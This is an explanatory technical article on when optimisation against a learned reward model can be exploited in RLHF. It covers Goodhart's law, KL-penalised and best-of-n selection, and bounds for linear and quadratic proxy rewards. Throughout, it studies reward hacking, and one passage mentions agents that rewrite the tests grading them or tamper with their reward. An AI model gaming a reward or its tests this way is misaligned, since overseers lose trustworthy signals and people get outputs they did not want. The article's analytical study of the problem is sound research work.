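# Bounding the exploitation of reward models under optimisation

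## What does it mean to exploit a reward model, and what would a bound show?

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's output, usually a piece of text, by estimating how much people would like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human judgements and then adjust a language model so that its outputs score higher. The score stands in for what people want, which nobody can write down or measure directly. Where the score is inaccurate, a system optimised hard enough can get high scores with outputs that people would not want. Researchers call this reward hacking, reward overoptimisation or exploitation of the reward model.

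Such stand-ins are common. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists user ratings as stand-ins for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. The true reward, r*, is the quantity people want to raise, and the proxy reward, r̂, is the score that training raises instead. People usually can't observe r*, so they can't simply check r̂ against it at the outputs that matter. Theorists who study bounds try to work out in advance how bad the outcome can get, given the form of r̂, the data behind it and the limits on the optimiser.

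### From comparisons to a score

People compare two answers more easily and more reliably than they grade one on a scale, so the training data for a reward model usually consist of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, turns scores into choice probabilities:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

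Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)). This is logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so a raw score of 7 means nothing by itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore shifted each reward model so that the starting policy's average score was zero before comparing the models.

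*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual architecture of a reward model. A language model encodes the prompt and the answer in its final hidden state, which is a long vector of numbers, and a small linear layer with a single output turns that vector into a score. The proxy is therefore a linear function of the features in the hidden state, even though those features depend on the text in a complicated way.

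### Optimising against the score

A policy is a probability distribution over outputs, and the reference policy is the model before anyone optimises it against the proxy. The standard measure of how far an optimised policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref is the KL divergence:

K = average over outputs y drawn from π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

K is measured in nats when we use natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If a policy always gives one answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries, then K = log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

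Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the average of r̂ minus τK, where τ is the penalty strength. The exact solution, given in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), is the tilted policy, in which π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/τ). If one answer scores two points higher than another, the tilt multiplies its relative odds by e², about 7.4, at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1 the factor is e²⁰, about 485 million, so the reference policy's probabilities for the two answers hardly matter. Practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) only approximate the tilted policy.

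Best-of-n needs no retraining, since it draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Researchers conventionally put its KL divergence from the reference policy at log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 100 that is 4.605 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is about 5.9. The divergence grows slowly because each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

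The formula is an upper bound, although much of the literature had treated it as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a counterexample with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. At most, the best-of-n policy always returns the good one, so its KL divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long texts the error is small. If no output has a probability above one in a million under the reference policy, their result implies that the formula overstates the divergence at n = 100 by at most 0.02 nats.

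The number also depends on which divergence one picks. If the average runs over the reference policy's outputs instead of the selected ones, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of n − 1 − log n, or 94.4 at n = 100. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they note that a policy can also drift in ways that change neither reward. A guarantee such as "safe up to K nats" may therefore allow more optimisation with one method than with another.

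### A ceiling, a cap and a floor

The exploitation gap is the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in true reward, each counted from the reference policy. If the proxy rises by 3 points and the true reward by 1, the gap is 2. Counting gains removes the arbitrary zero of the scores, though the two rewards must still share a unit. Gao and colleagues read the gap as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward, and so as a sign of how far the policy exploits the proxy. (The sign varies in the literature: Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, subtract the proxy from the true reward.)

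People can still end up better off when there is a gap, as they did in the example just given. Overoptimisation is worse, because the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. Some faults in a reward model also don't show up in the gap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a poor output that the reference policy already favours and that the proxy scores as mediocre. Training can stall around such an output without any exploitation.

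"The reward is bounded" can mean three different things, and it pays to give them separate names:

- A ceiling on the proxy: r̂ has a finite maximum.
- A cap on the gap: over everything the optimiser can reach, proxy gain minus true gain stays below some number B.
- A floor under the true reward: over the same set, r* cannot fall below a stated level.

People who deploy a system care about the floor on true reward. The ceiling on proxy reward is the easiest bound to arrange, since anyone can clip a score, but it guarantees neither of the other two. Suppose x is the number of caveats in an answer. Let the true reward be x − x²/10, so that a few caveats help but many hurt, and let the proxy reward be x clipped at 5. Answers with 5 and 100 caveats both have a proxy reward of 5, but their true rewards are 2.5 and −900. Adding more caveats lowers the true reward without limit while the proxy reward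 stays at 5.

Nothing drives the optimiser along the flat part of a clipped score, but a small change to the score can. The smooth score 5x/(5 + x), where x is the number of caveats, also stays below 5 but keeps rising with x, so the answer with 100 caveats scores higher (4.76) than the one with 5 (2.5).

Two more pairs show other ways in which one property can hold without another. All three cases have x ≥ 0 and start at x = 0.

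| Proxy reward | True reward | Ceiling on the proxy | Cap on the gap | Floor under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, clipped at 5 | x − x²/10 | yes | no | no |
| x + sin x | x | no | yes (at most 1) | yes |
| x | x/(1 + x) | no | no | yes |

In the second row, the proxy rises without limit but does no harm, because the true reward rises with it. So the lack of a maximum proxy score doesn't prove danger either. But a cap of B implies a floor for any policy that scores at least as well as the reference policy on the proxy, because such a policy can have lost at most B points of true reward. A ceiling and a floor together imply a cap.

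Experiments with real language models support the warning about ceilings, though some ceilings helped. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a small open model, Gemma2-2B, on several reshaped versions of a learned score. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the results with the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means parity. With the unshaped score, the length-controlled win rate fell to 0.1%. With each score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean, it was 0.0%, and the average response more than tripled in length. The clipping band moves with the running mean, so this doesn't cleanly test a fixed ceiling. A shifted sigmoid, which always stays between 0 and 1, is a closer test, and hacking still set in later in training. However, a fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce the damage, and a sigmoid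 centred on the score of a reference answer reached a win rate of 70.8%. Ceilings therefore often help in practice, but they do so by changing the course of training and don't guarantee anything about the true reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) derives a lower bound on the gain in true reward, equal to the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Optimising this bound prevents reward hacking in the paper's sense, but it may also achieve nothing, because in some problems no policy lifts the bound above zero even though better policies exist. By contrast, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives conditions under which optimising a proxy that omits some of the things people value drives those things to their minimum, and true utility can end up arbitrarily low.

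Both the cap and the floor are defined over a set of outputs or policies that the optimiser can reach, and a bound means little unless that set is specified. The set might be every possible text, every policy within K nats of the reference, or only the policies along one training run. A cap that holds for every output also holds for every policy's average, since an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. A cap on the average does not limit each output, because a policy can do well on average and still occasionally produce a disastrous one.

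### Directions and curvature

To study where a proxy fails, theorists start at a point x, pick a direction vector v, and examine what happens at x + tv as t grows. They do this in three kinds of space.

In the space of output features, a point is the vector that the reward model computes from a text, and a direction might correspond to greater length or a more confident tone. If the output layer is linear, moving a distance t along a direction v changes the score by t times a constant. Some points in this space don't correspond to any text that anyone could write.

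Each point in the space of policies is a list of probabilities. The average reward is linear in those probabilities, but they must stay between 0 and 1, so a policy can move only a finite distance in any direction. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) works with policies and measures disagreement by the angle between the proxy and the true reward, while *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) considers only whether the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

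The third space is parameter space, where each point is a setting of the network's weights. Weights can grow without limit, and their effect on the outputs is highly nonlinear. A statement such as "the proxy is unbounded in direction v" can be true of features and false of policies, so it has to specify which space it refers to.

The slope of a proxy at one point does not determine how the proxy behaves far away. We can picture the proxy as the height of a landscape over a flat map. Curvature along a direction is the rate at which the slope changes as one walks that way. It is negative if the ground bends down, positive if it bends up, and zero if the slope stays constant. Suppose the height is −x² + 0.1y², where x is the distance east of the origin and y the distance north. The ground falls steeply to the east. To the north it looks level at first, but the height is 10 after 10 steps and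 1,000 after 100. The curvatures along these two principal axes, −2 and 0.2, are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Every other direction on this quadratic surface has a curvature between those two values. North-east has −0.9 and looks safe. Someone who tries only a handful of directions can miss those that lead up, but a positive largest eigenvalue shows that at least one exists.

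### Goodhart's law

The idea is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. In its familiar form, the law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

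In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise: if the proxy equals the true reward plus random error, the outputs with the highest scores tend to have lucky errors. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a basketball team picked on height alone, which will play worse than the general link between height and skill suggests. If the true reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy comes from the true reward. The gap between the proxy and the true reward then grows without limit, but the true reward keeps rising, so this mechanism cannot produce overoptimisation as long as the errors are normal. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of the true reward, the proxy and the true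 reward are negatively correlated among the top scores.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outputs into a region where the proxy no longer tracks true reward as it did in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but worse at ten times the length. Gao and colleagues expected this mechanism to account for most of the decline in true reward in their experiments.

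Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, umbrellas are correlated with rain, but carrying one does not make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own aims manipulates the proxy.

Mathematical bounds mostly address the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart. They treat r̂ and r* as fixed functions and limit the difference between them. Bounds for the regressional form rely on assumptions about the tails of the error, while those for the extremal form rely on assumptions about data, curvature or distance from the reference policy. Causal Goodhart needs little separate treatment here, because if length correlates with quality without causing it, a proxy that rewards length has an error that depends on length, and a bound on that error applies whatever its origin.

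The adversarial form breaks the assumption of fixed functions, so a theorem about a fixed r̂ does not cover a policy that can change r̂. Gao and colleagues left this form out in 2022 because their models were too weak for such strategies, but the April 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists agents that rewrite the tests that grade them or tamper with the reward itself.

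## When can a linear proxy reward be pushed up without limit?

A linear proxy is the easiest fixed proxy to analyse. Let x be the feature vector of an output, θ̂ the proxy's weights and θ* the true weights, so that r̂(x) = θ̂·x and r*(x) = θ*·x. The weights θ̂ are estimated from preference data, which determine them more precisely in some directions than in others, but we take them as given for now. Because a linear reward has the same slope everywhere, only a penalty or a limit on the outputs the optimiser can reach will stop it from increasing the reward further.

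A move from x to x + tv changes the proxy by tθ̂·v. If θ̂·v is positive and the optimiser can keep moving along v indefinitely, the proxy grows without limit. The true reward changes by tθ*·v over the same move, so the exploitation gap is t(θ̂ − θ*)·v. If the proxy overestimates the slope along v even slightly, this gap also grows without limit as t increases.

Suppose x has two features, accuracy and the number of superfluous paragraphs. Let the true weights be (1, −0.1) and the proxy's weights be θ̂ = (1, 0.2), so the proxy has the wrong sign on superfluous paragraphs. Each one adds 0.2 to the proxy and takes 0.1 from the true reward, which widens the gap by 0.3. Greater accuracy raises both rewards equally. The proxy increases fastest in the direction of θ̂, and a step of θ̂ adds 1.04 to the proxy and 0.98 to the true reward. An unconstrained optimiser moving in this direction would therefore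 raise the true reward almost as much as the proxy, despite the wrong sign.

### Open directions in the feasible set

But accuracy cannot exceed 1, so once an answer is fully accurate, only padding can raise the proxy further. The optimiser then keeps adding padding forever, and the true reward falls without limit.

A set with flat sides can be written as all x with Ax ≤ b. The optimiser can move in a direction v forever if Av ≤ 0, because no constraint gets tighter along the way. If the set is non-empty, the proxy θ̂·x has a finite maximum exactly when θ̂·v ≤ 0 for every such v. If θ̂·v > 0 for even one of them, the proxy grows without limit in that direction. Otherwise, Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, implies that θ̂ = Aᵀλ for some vector λ of non-negative numbers. Then θ̂·x = λ·Ax ≤ λ·b for every feasible x, so the proxy cannot exceed λ·b.

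With a limit of 20 extra paragraphs, the example passes the test. The maximum proxy reward is 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5, which the optimiser reaches with a fully accurate answer that has 20 paragraphs of padding. The true reward of that answer is −1, lower than the 0 for an inaccurate answer with no padding. We can use the same test to check whether the gap between proxy and true reward is bounded above over the whole set, by replacing θ̂ with θ̂ − θ*. Replacing θ̂ with −θ* instead checks whether the true reward is bounded below.

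If a region has curved sides rather than flat ones, a linear proxy can grow without limit even when it doesn't increase along any straight line that stays in the region forever. For example, in the region above the parabola x₂ = x₁², the only direction you can follow forever is straight up, and the proxy r̂ = x₁ doesn't change in that direction. But r̂ has no upper bound, because the parabola contains points with every value of x₁.

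If the features are bounded, a linear proxy reward cannot be pushed up without limit in any direction. When every feature vector has length at most B, the proxy's error differs between any two outputs by at most 2B‖θ̂ − θ*‖, where θ̂ and θ* are the proxy and true weights. Many published guarantees start from such a bound. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) assumes known limits on both the features and the true weights, which rules out unlimited growth. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) rescales its feature vectors to length 1, so B = 1. Policies in a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, also form a bounded set with flat sides, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* bounds its diameter.

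### A Gaussian reference policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty allows every output but penalises shifting probability towards outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. If the reference policy's feature vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, we can derive everything from the tilted policy in three steps.

First, the logarithm of the tilted density is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + θ̂·x/τ, plus a constant. Completing the square turns this into the log-density of another Gaussian with the same covariance and a new mean:

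mean shift = Σθ̂/τ.

The policy therefore moves along Σθ̂ rather than θ̂. A feature that varies widely under the reference policy tends to shift a lot, while one that never varies doesn't shift at all, whatever its weight in the proxy.

Second, the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance is half the squared shift, measured with Σ⁻¹:

K = θ̂ᵀΣθ̂/(2τ²).

The quantity θ̂ᵀΣθ̂ is the variance of the proxy under the reference policy. If σ̂ is its standard deviation, then σ̂/τ = √(2K).

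Third, the gain in each reward is its weight vector times the mean shift. For the proxy this is σ̂²/τ, or σ̂√(2K). For the true reward it is θ*ᵀΣθ̂/τ, where the numerator is the covariance of the two rewards. If ρ is their correlation under the reference policy and σ* is the standard deviation of the true reward, then

true gain = ρσ*√(2K).

If ρ = 0.5, σ* = 1 and K = 8, then √(2K) = 4, so the proxy rises by four of its own standard deviations and the true reward rises by 2. Optimising the true reward directly would raise it by 4 at the same KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* shows by a duality argument that no policy can do better at that K. The correlation is therefore the fraction of the best possible gain that optimising the proxy achieves. A weak proxy also needs more divergence to reach the same gain. Here a gain of 2 takes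 8 nats, whereas optimising the true reward directly would take 2.

The gap, (σ̂ − ρσ*)√(2K), depends on the proxy's scale. In the worked case, where σ̂ = 1, it is 2. If we halve every proxy score, so that σ̂ = 0.5, the gap disappears at every K, although the correlation is still only 0.5. Halving the scores has the same effect on the policy as doubling τ, so the optimiser can still reach the same set of policies. In this model, a large gap may mean only that the proxy's scores are spread too widely.

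Because the Gaussian has thin tails, the tilted policy's average proxy reward is finite for any fixed τ and grows without limit only as τ goes to zero. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the general condition that the tilted policy's normalising constant must be finite. Suppose instead that a single feature x follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and r̂ = x. The tilted mean is then τ/(τ − 1), which is 2 at τ = 2 and 11 at τ = 1.1. At τ = 1 or below, the penalised objective has no maximum, and the proxy can rise without limit despite the penalty.

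### In this model the true reward never turns down

If ρ is positive, the true reward rises with every further nat, though more and more slowly. If ρ is negative, it falls from the start, so neither case produces a peak.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same pattern for best-of-n with linear rewards and Gaussian features. The gain in true reward is ρσ* times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For n = 1,000, that expected maximum is about 3.24, so the gain is 1.62 when ρ = 0.5 and σ* = 1, compared with 1.72 for a tilted policy with the same nominal divergence.

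They assume that the proxy is right about the features that matter and wrong only about features that people don't care about. Their formula also requires the two groups of features to be uncorrelated under the reference policy. Otherwise, optimising the proxy can lower the true reward. Suppose people care only about accuracy, while the proxy gives equal weight to accuracy and flattery. Let accuracy have a standard deviation of 1 and flattery 2, with a correlation of −0.8 because flattering answers are usually less accurate. The covariance of the two rewards is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so ρ is about −0.45, and at K = 8 the true reward has fallen by 1.8. Inspecting the weights alone would not have revealed the problem, because the proxy gives accuracy exactly the right weight and the sign of the gain depends on θ*ᵀΣθ̂, not on θ*·θ̂.

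Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, rule this case out by requiring the true reward to vary more than the error. In the flattery example, the error has four times the variance of the true reward. They model optimisation as keeping only the outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the true reward again rises without limit, but the correlation between the two rewards among the remaining outputs goes to zero. If the error is Gaussian, independent of the true reward and equal to it in variance, the correlation is 0.71 across all outputs. Among outputs more than four standard deviations above the mean proxy score, the correlation is only about 0.2, but the average true reward is three standard deviations above its overall mean. Weak correlation among the top scorers is therefore poor evidence of overoptimisation.

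Measurements on language models do show a peak. When Yu and colleagues applied best-of-n to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, accuracy on school maths problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They note that their linear-Gaussian setting is not a realistic model of language or rewards. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve d(α − βd), where d = √K, to their best-of-n results. The linear-Gaussian model gives the first term, with α = ρσ*√2, and sets β to zero, so the fitted β measures how far the experiment departs from the model.

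### What a peak implies

We can say more precisely what has to go wrong. Let m(s) be the average true reward among the reference policy's outputs with proxy score s, for a given prompt. The tilted policy and best-of-n both select by score alone. They change how often each score occurs but leave m(s) as it was, so if m never decreases, stronger selection cannot lower the average true reward. In the Gaussian case m is a straight line with slope ρσ*/σ̂. A peak under either method means that m turns down somewhere among the high scores, at least on some prompts. (PPO's approximate solution may also favour the worse of two outputs with equal scores.)

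The feasible set can cause this downturn, as in the padding example, where only padded answers can get the highest scores. Curvature can cause it too, if a feature helps up to a point and then hurts. A third possible cause is that the outputs are not Gaussian. Suppose the reference policy gives a mediocre answer half the time, with both rewards at 0, and a good answer 49% of the time, with both at 1. In the remaining 1% it produces an exploit with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −5. The two rewards are still positively correlated, at 0.43.

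| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Tilted, τ = 1 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Tilted, τ = 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| Limit as τ goes to 0 | 2 | −5 |

A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards guarantees that a sufficiently weak tilt increases the true reward. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves that the true gain of any tilted policy equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and the ratio of the tilted policy's probability to the reference policy's. The result does not assume linear rewards or Gaussian outputs. For a weak tilt, the ratio is close to 1 plus the centred proxy reward divided by τ, so the gain is close to ρσ*σ̂/τ, as in the Gaussian model. As τ shrinks, the exponential gives more weight to the highest proxy scores, and the overall correlation provides little information about the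 true reward there.

### How much rests on linearity in known features

Both rewards in the three-answer example are linear if we take the pair (r̂, r*) as the feature vector. The same is true of any two rewards, so linearity alone can't prevent a peak. The Gaussian assumption prevented one, and it only has to hold for the two rewards jointly. Karczewski and colleagues use this condition to compare a policy tilted by an approximate reward with one tilted by the true reward. The KL divergence between them is (1 − R²) times the divergence between the original policy and the one tilted by the true reward, where R² is the share of the true reward's variance that the approximation explains.

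Linear proxies worked well under strong optimisation in one of their experiments. The researchers fitted linear predictors of molecular properties, such as weight and ring count, and tilted a molecule generator by up to five standard deviations of the predicted property in either direction. The average properties of the generated molecules moved steadily in the intended direction. Five standard deviations is a lot of optimisation pressure, equivalent to 12.5 nats in the Gaussian model. But simple chemical properties are much easier to predict than human approval.

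Linearity in *known* features matters more for algorithms that have to learn the weights or guard against wrong ones. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes it for simplicity in its analysis of learning from preferences. Yu and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that many reward models have a linear output layer. That justifies a linear r̂, but people's preferences need not be linear in the hidden state that feeds that layer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove their regret bounds for true rewards that are linear in known features, but acknowledge that the true rewards in most of their test environments are not linear in any features a designer would be likely to know in advance.

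In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested what happens when the assumed features are wrong. They trained one policy against the worst reward that correlates with the proxy to a given degree, and another against the worst such reward that is also linear in the proxy's features. They then evaluated both policies on rewards built from the true features, some of which were absent in training. In a pandemic simulator, for instance, the proxy omitted the political cost of lockdowns. The policy trained with the linear assumption performed worse under these rewards, while the one trained without it lost little performance.

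## Which eigenvalue conditions keep a quadratic proxy reward bounded?

The slope of a quadratic proxy changes from point to point, so unlike a linear proxy it can have a peak without any outside limit. Such a proxy can encode the fact that a few caveats help and many hurt, or that two features are worth more together than apart. It is also the simplest approximation to a smooth reward that includes curvature. The general form is

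r̂(x) = b·x + ½xᵀQx,

where b is a vector of weights and Q is a symmetric matrix. Q is the Hessian of the proxy, so its eigenvalues are the curvatures along the principal axes.

### The condition over the whole space

We can derive the condition from the definition. Moving from x to x + tv gives

r̂(x + tv) = r̂(x) + t(b + Qx)·v + ½t²vᵀQv.

For large t, the t² term outweighs the t term. If vᵀQv is positive, the proxy grows without limit along v, whatever b is. If vᵀQv is negative, the proxy eventually falls. If vᵀQv is zero, the proxy changes at the constant rate (b + Qx)·v, as in the linear case.

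The principal axes turn this into a test for all directions at once. Let zᵢ and βᵢ be the coordinates of x and b along the i-th axis, and λᵢ the eigenvalue there. The proxy is then a sum of separate functions of one variable:

r̂ = Σ (βᵢzᵢ + ½λᵢzᵢ²).

An axis with a negative eigenvalue contributes a parabola that peaks at zᵢ = −βᵢ/λᵢ with height −βᵢ²/(2λᵢ). An axis with a zero eigenvalue contributes a straight line, which has a finite maximum only if βᵢ = 0. A positive eigenvalue rules out a maximum altogether. The proxy therefore has a finite maximum over the whole space exactly when Q has no positive eigenvalue and b has no component in the directions where Q is zero. Adding up the heights of the peaks gives

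maximum of r̂ = −½bᵀQ⁺b,

where Q⁺, the pseudoinverse, inverts the non-zero eigenvalues of Q and leaves the zeros alone.

A single small positive eigenvalue is enough to make the proxy reward unbounded. For example, Q = diag(−2, 0.1) and b = (2, 0) give r̂ = 2x₁ − x₁² + 0.05x₂². The first feature contributes at most 1, at x₁ = 1. The second adds 0.05 at x₂ = 1, 5 at x₂ = 10 and 500 at x₂ = 100. If all the training examples have x₂ between −1 and 1, the positive eigenvalue never changes their scores by more than 0.05, which label noise could easily hide, but it determines almost the whole score far from the data in the x₂ direction.

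A bounded proxy can still have a very high maximum. If the second eigenvalue is −0.001 and b = (2, 1), the proxy is bounded, but its maximum is 501, at x₂ = 1,000. The maximum along an axis is proportional to 1/|λᵢ|, so in a nearly flat direction where b is nonzero, the proxy behaves much like a linear one over any realistic distance.

The same test can tell us whether there is a cap on the exploitation gap. If the true reward is also quadratic, with matrix Q*, then the gap is a quadratic with matrix Q − Q*. A cap over the whole space requires that Q − Q* have no positive eigenvalue, which means that the proxy must bend down at least as sharply as the true reward in every direction. With a true reward of −x² and a proxy of −½x², both rewards have a ceiling of 0, but the gap is ½x² and has no cap. (A strong enough KL penalty can offset a positive eigenvalue, at least when the reference policy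 is Gaussian.)

### Feasible sets with flat sides

A positive eigenvalue does not make the proxy unbounded if the optimiser can move only a limited distance in the directions where the proxy curves upward. If every feature has a lower and an upper limit, any quadratic proxy has a maximum. Features with a limit on only one side are harder to handle. Counts, for example, cannot be negative but have no natural maximum. Let the feasible set be all x with Gx ≤ h, where we use h because b now appears in the proxy.

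In 1956 Frank and Wolfe proved that a quadratic function bounded below on a flat-sided set reaches its minimum at some point of the set, as Martínez-Legaz, Noll and Sosa recount in *Non-polyhedral extensions of the Frank-and-Wolfe theorem* (2018). With the signs reversed, a quadratic proxy bounded above on such a set reaches its maximum at some feasible point, where further optimisation cannot raise it. By contrast, the smooth score 5x/(5 + x) approaches 5 as x grows but never reaches it.

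If the region has curved sides, a bounded quadratic proxy may never reach a maximum. Dong and Tam (2016), in *On the Solution Existence of Nonconvex Quadratic Programming Problems in Hilbert Spaces*, give an example that amounts to the proxy 2x₂x₃ − 2x₁ on the region where x₂² ≤ x₁ and x₃² ≤ x₁ + 1. The best score is 0.83 at x₁ = 1 and 0.9975 at x₁ = 100, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. An optimiser would keep moving outwards for smaller and smaller gains in the proxy, while the true reward could change by any amount. If only one constraint is curved, and it is a convex quadratic, a bounded quadratic proxy always reaches its maximum, a result that Dong and Tam credit to Luo and Zhang.

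Some features, such as the number of paragraphs, can only take whole-number values. The theorem still holds on flat-sided sets with any number of such features if all the coefficients are rational. Del Pia and Sommerfeld (2026), in *Frank-Wolfe Theorems for Mixed Integer Quadratic Optimization*, extend the theorem to some sets with curved sides and show that a single whole-number feature never causes the property to fail.

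### Eaves's test along feasible rays

Frank and Wolfe's theorem applies to a proxy that is already known to have a ceiling. In 1971 Eaves supplied a test for whether it has one. If the feasible set is non-empty, the proxy has a finite maximum exactly when two conditions hold for every v with Gv ≤ 0, that is, for every direction the optimiser can follow forever:

- vᵀQv ≤ 0.
- If vᵀQv = 0, then (b + Qx)·v ≤ 0 at every feasible x.

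Dong and Tam give the equivalent conditions for minimisation and note that they are necessary and sufficient when the constraints are linear. If Q = 0, only the second condition matters, and it reduces to b·v ≤ 0, the test for linear proxies.

Suppose an answer has two features, both counts, and the proxy is −x₁x₂. The eigenvalues of Q are 1 and −1, so the proxy has no maximum over the whole space. But the positive eigenvalue belongs to the direction (1, −1), and following it eventually makes the second count negative. A direction that stays feasible indefinitely has no negative entries, so vᵀQv = −2v₁v₂ is never positive. The directions with zero curvature change only one count, and the proxy never rises along them. Both conditions hold, and the maximum is 0.

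Adding x₁ to the proxy gives x₁ − x₁x₂. Along (1, 0) the curvature is still zero, but the slope is now 1 − x₂, so the proxy falls from any starting point with x₂ above 1 and rises without bound from a point with x₂ = 0. The second condition therefore has to hold at every feasible point, and checking it only at one typical output could miss the problem.

The expansion in t shows that both conditions are necessary. They are also sufficient if no quadratic can grow without limit along a curved path while staying bounded on every straight one. *Complexity, Exactness, and Rationality in Polynomial Optimization* (2020) proves that no polynomial of degree three or less can do this on a flat-sided set.

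If such a proxy exists, there are feasible points farther and farther from the origin whose scores grow without limit, each scoring higher than every feasible point closer to the origin. The directions of infinitely many of these points approach a limit d, and the optimiser can follow d forever. From one of these points, p, far from the origin, a small step against d leads closer to the origin and so lowers the score. Moving from p along d also lowers the score eventually, because the score is bounded on that ray and is not constant. But a much later point q has a higher score than p and lies in almost exactly the direction d from it. Along the line through p and q, the score must therefore rise, fall and rise again, which is impossible because a parabola turns only once. The full proof deals separately with points on the boundary of the set. The result fails for polynomials of degree four,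 so the ray test does not work for general functions.

### Why the test is hard to run

Checking the curvature condition over the whole space requires only the largest eigenvalue of Q, which standard software can compute even for matrices with thousands of rows. With one-sided limits, vᵀQv must be non-positive only for feasible directions v, and the eigenvalues of Q alone no longer determine whether this holds. If the only limits are that features cannot be negative, the condition is that −Q must be *copositive*. A matrix M is copositive if xᵀMx ≥ 0 for every vector x without negative entries. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) notes that an algorithm can check in polynomial time that a matrix has no negative eigenvalue, whereas checking copositivity is NP-hard. No known algorithm can therefore check copositivity in polynomial time for every matrix.

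The difficulty lies in choosing which features to leave at zero. Suppose we want the unit vector v, with no negative entries, that maximises vᵀQv. Its positive entries must form an eigenvector of the corresponding block of Q, but we don't know in advance which entries are positive, so a direct search has to examine every block. With 20 features there are 1,048,575 blocks, and each further feature roughly doubles the number. For general flat-sided cones, the problem remains difficult even with few features. *Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming in Polynomial Time* (2026) cites a proof that it is W[1]-hard in the number of variables, which makes it unlikely that any algorithm's running time is a fixed power of the input's length multiplied by some function of the number of variables.

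Even when a quadratic proxy certainly has a finite maximum, that maximum can be hard to compute. *Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming in Polynomial Time* includes an example that we can restate as a proxy. Each feature yⱼ lies between 0 and 1, Σaⱼyⱼ must equal some target, and the proxy is Σ(yⱼ² − yⱼ). Each term is 0 if yⱼ is 0 or 1, and negative in between, so the maximum is 0 exactly when some subset of the numbers aⱼ adds up to the target. With the numbers 4, 7 and 9, it is 0 for a target of 13 but below 0 for a target of 12. In general, deciding whether such a subset exists is the NP-complete subset-sum problem. Every eigenvalue here is positive, but a single positive eigenvalue is enough to make the problem hard. The same paper uses a construction by Pardalos and Vavasis in which one squared term encodes the NP-complete question of whether a network contains a given number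 of nodes that are all connected to one another.

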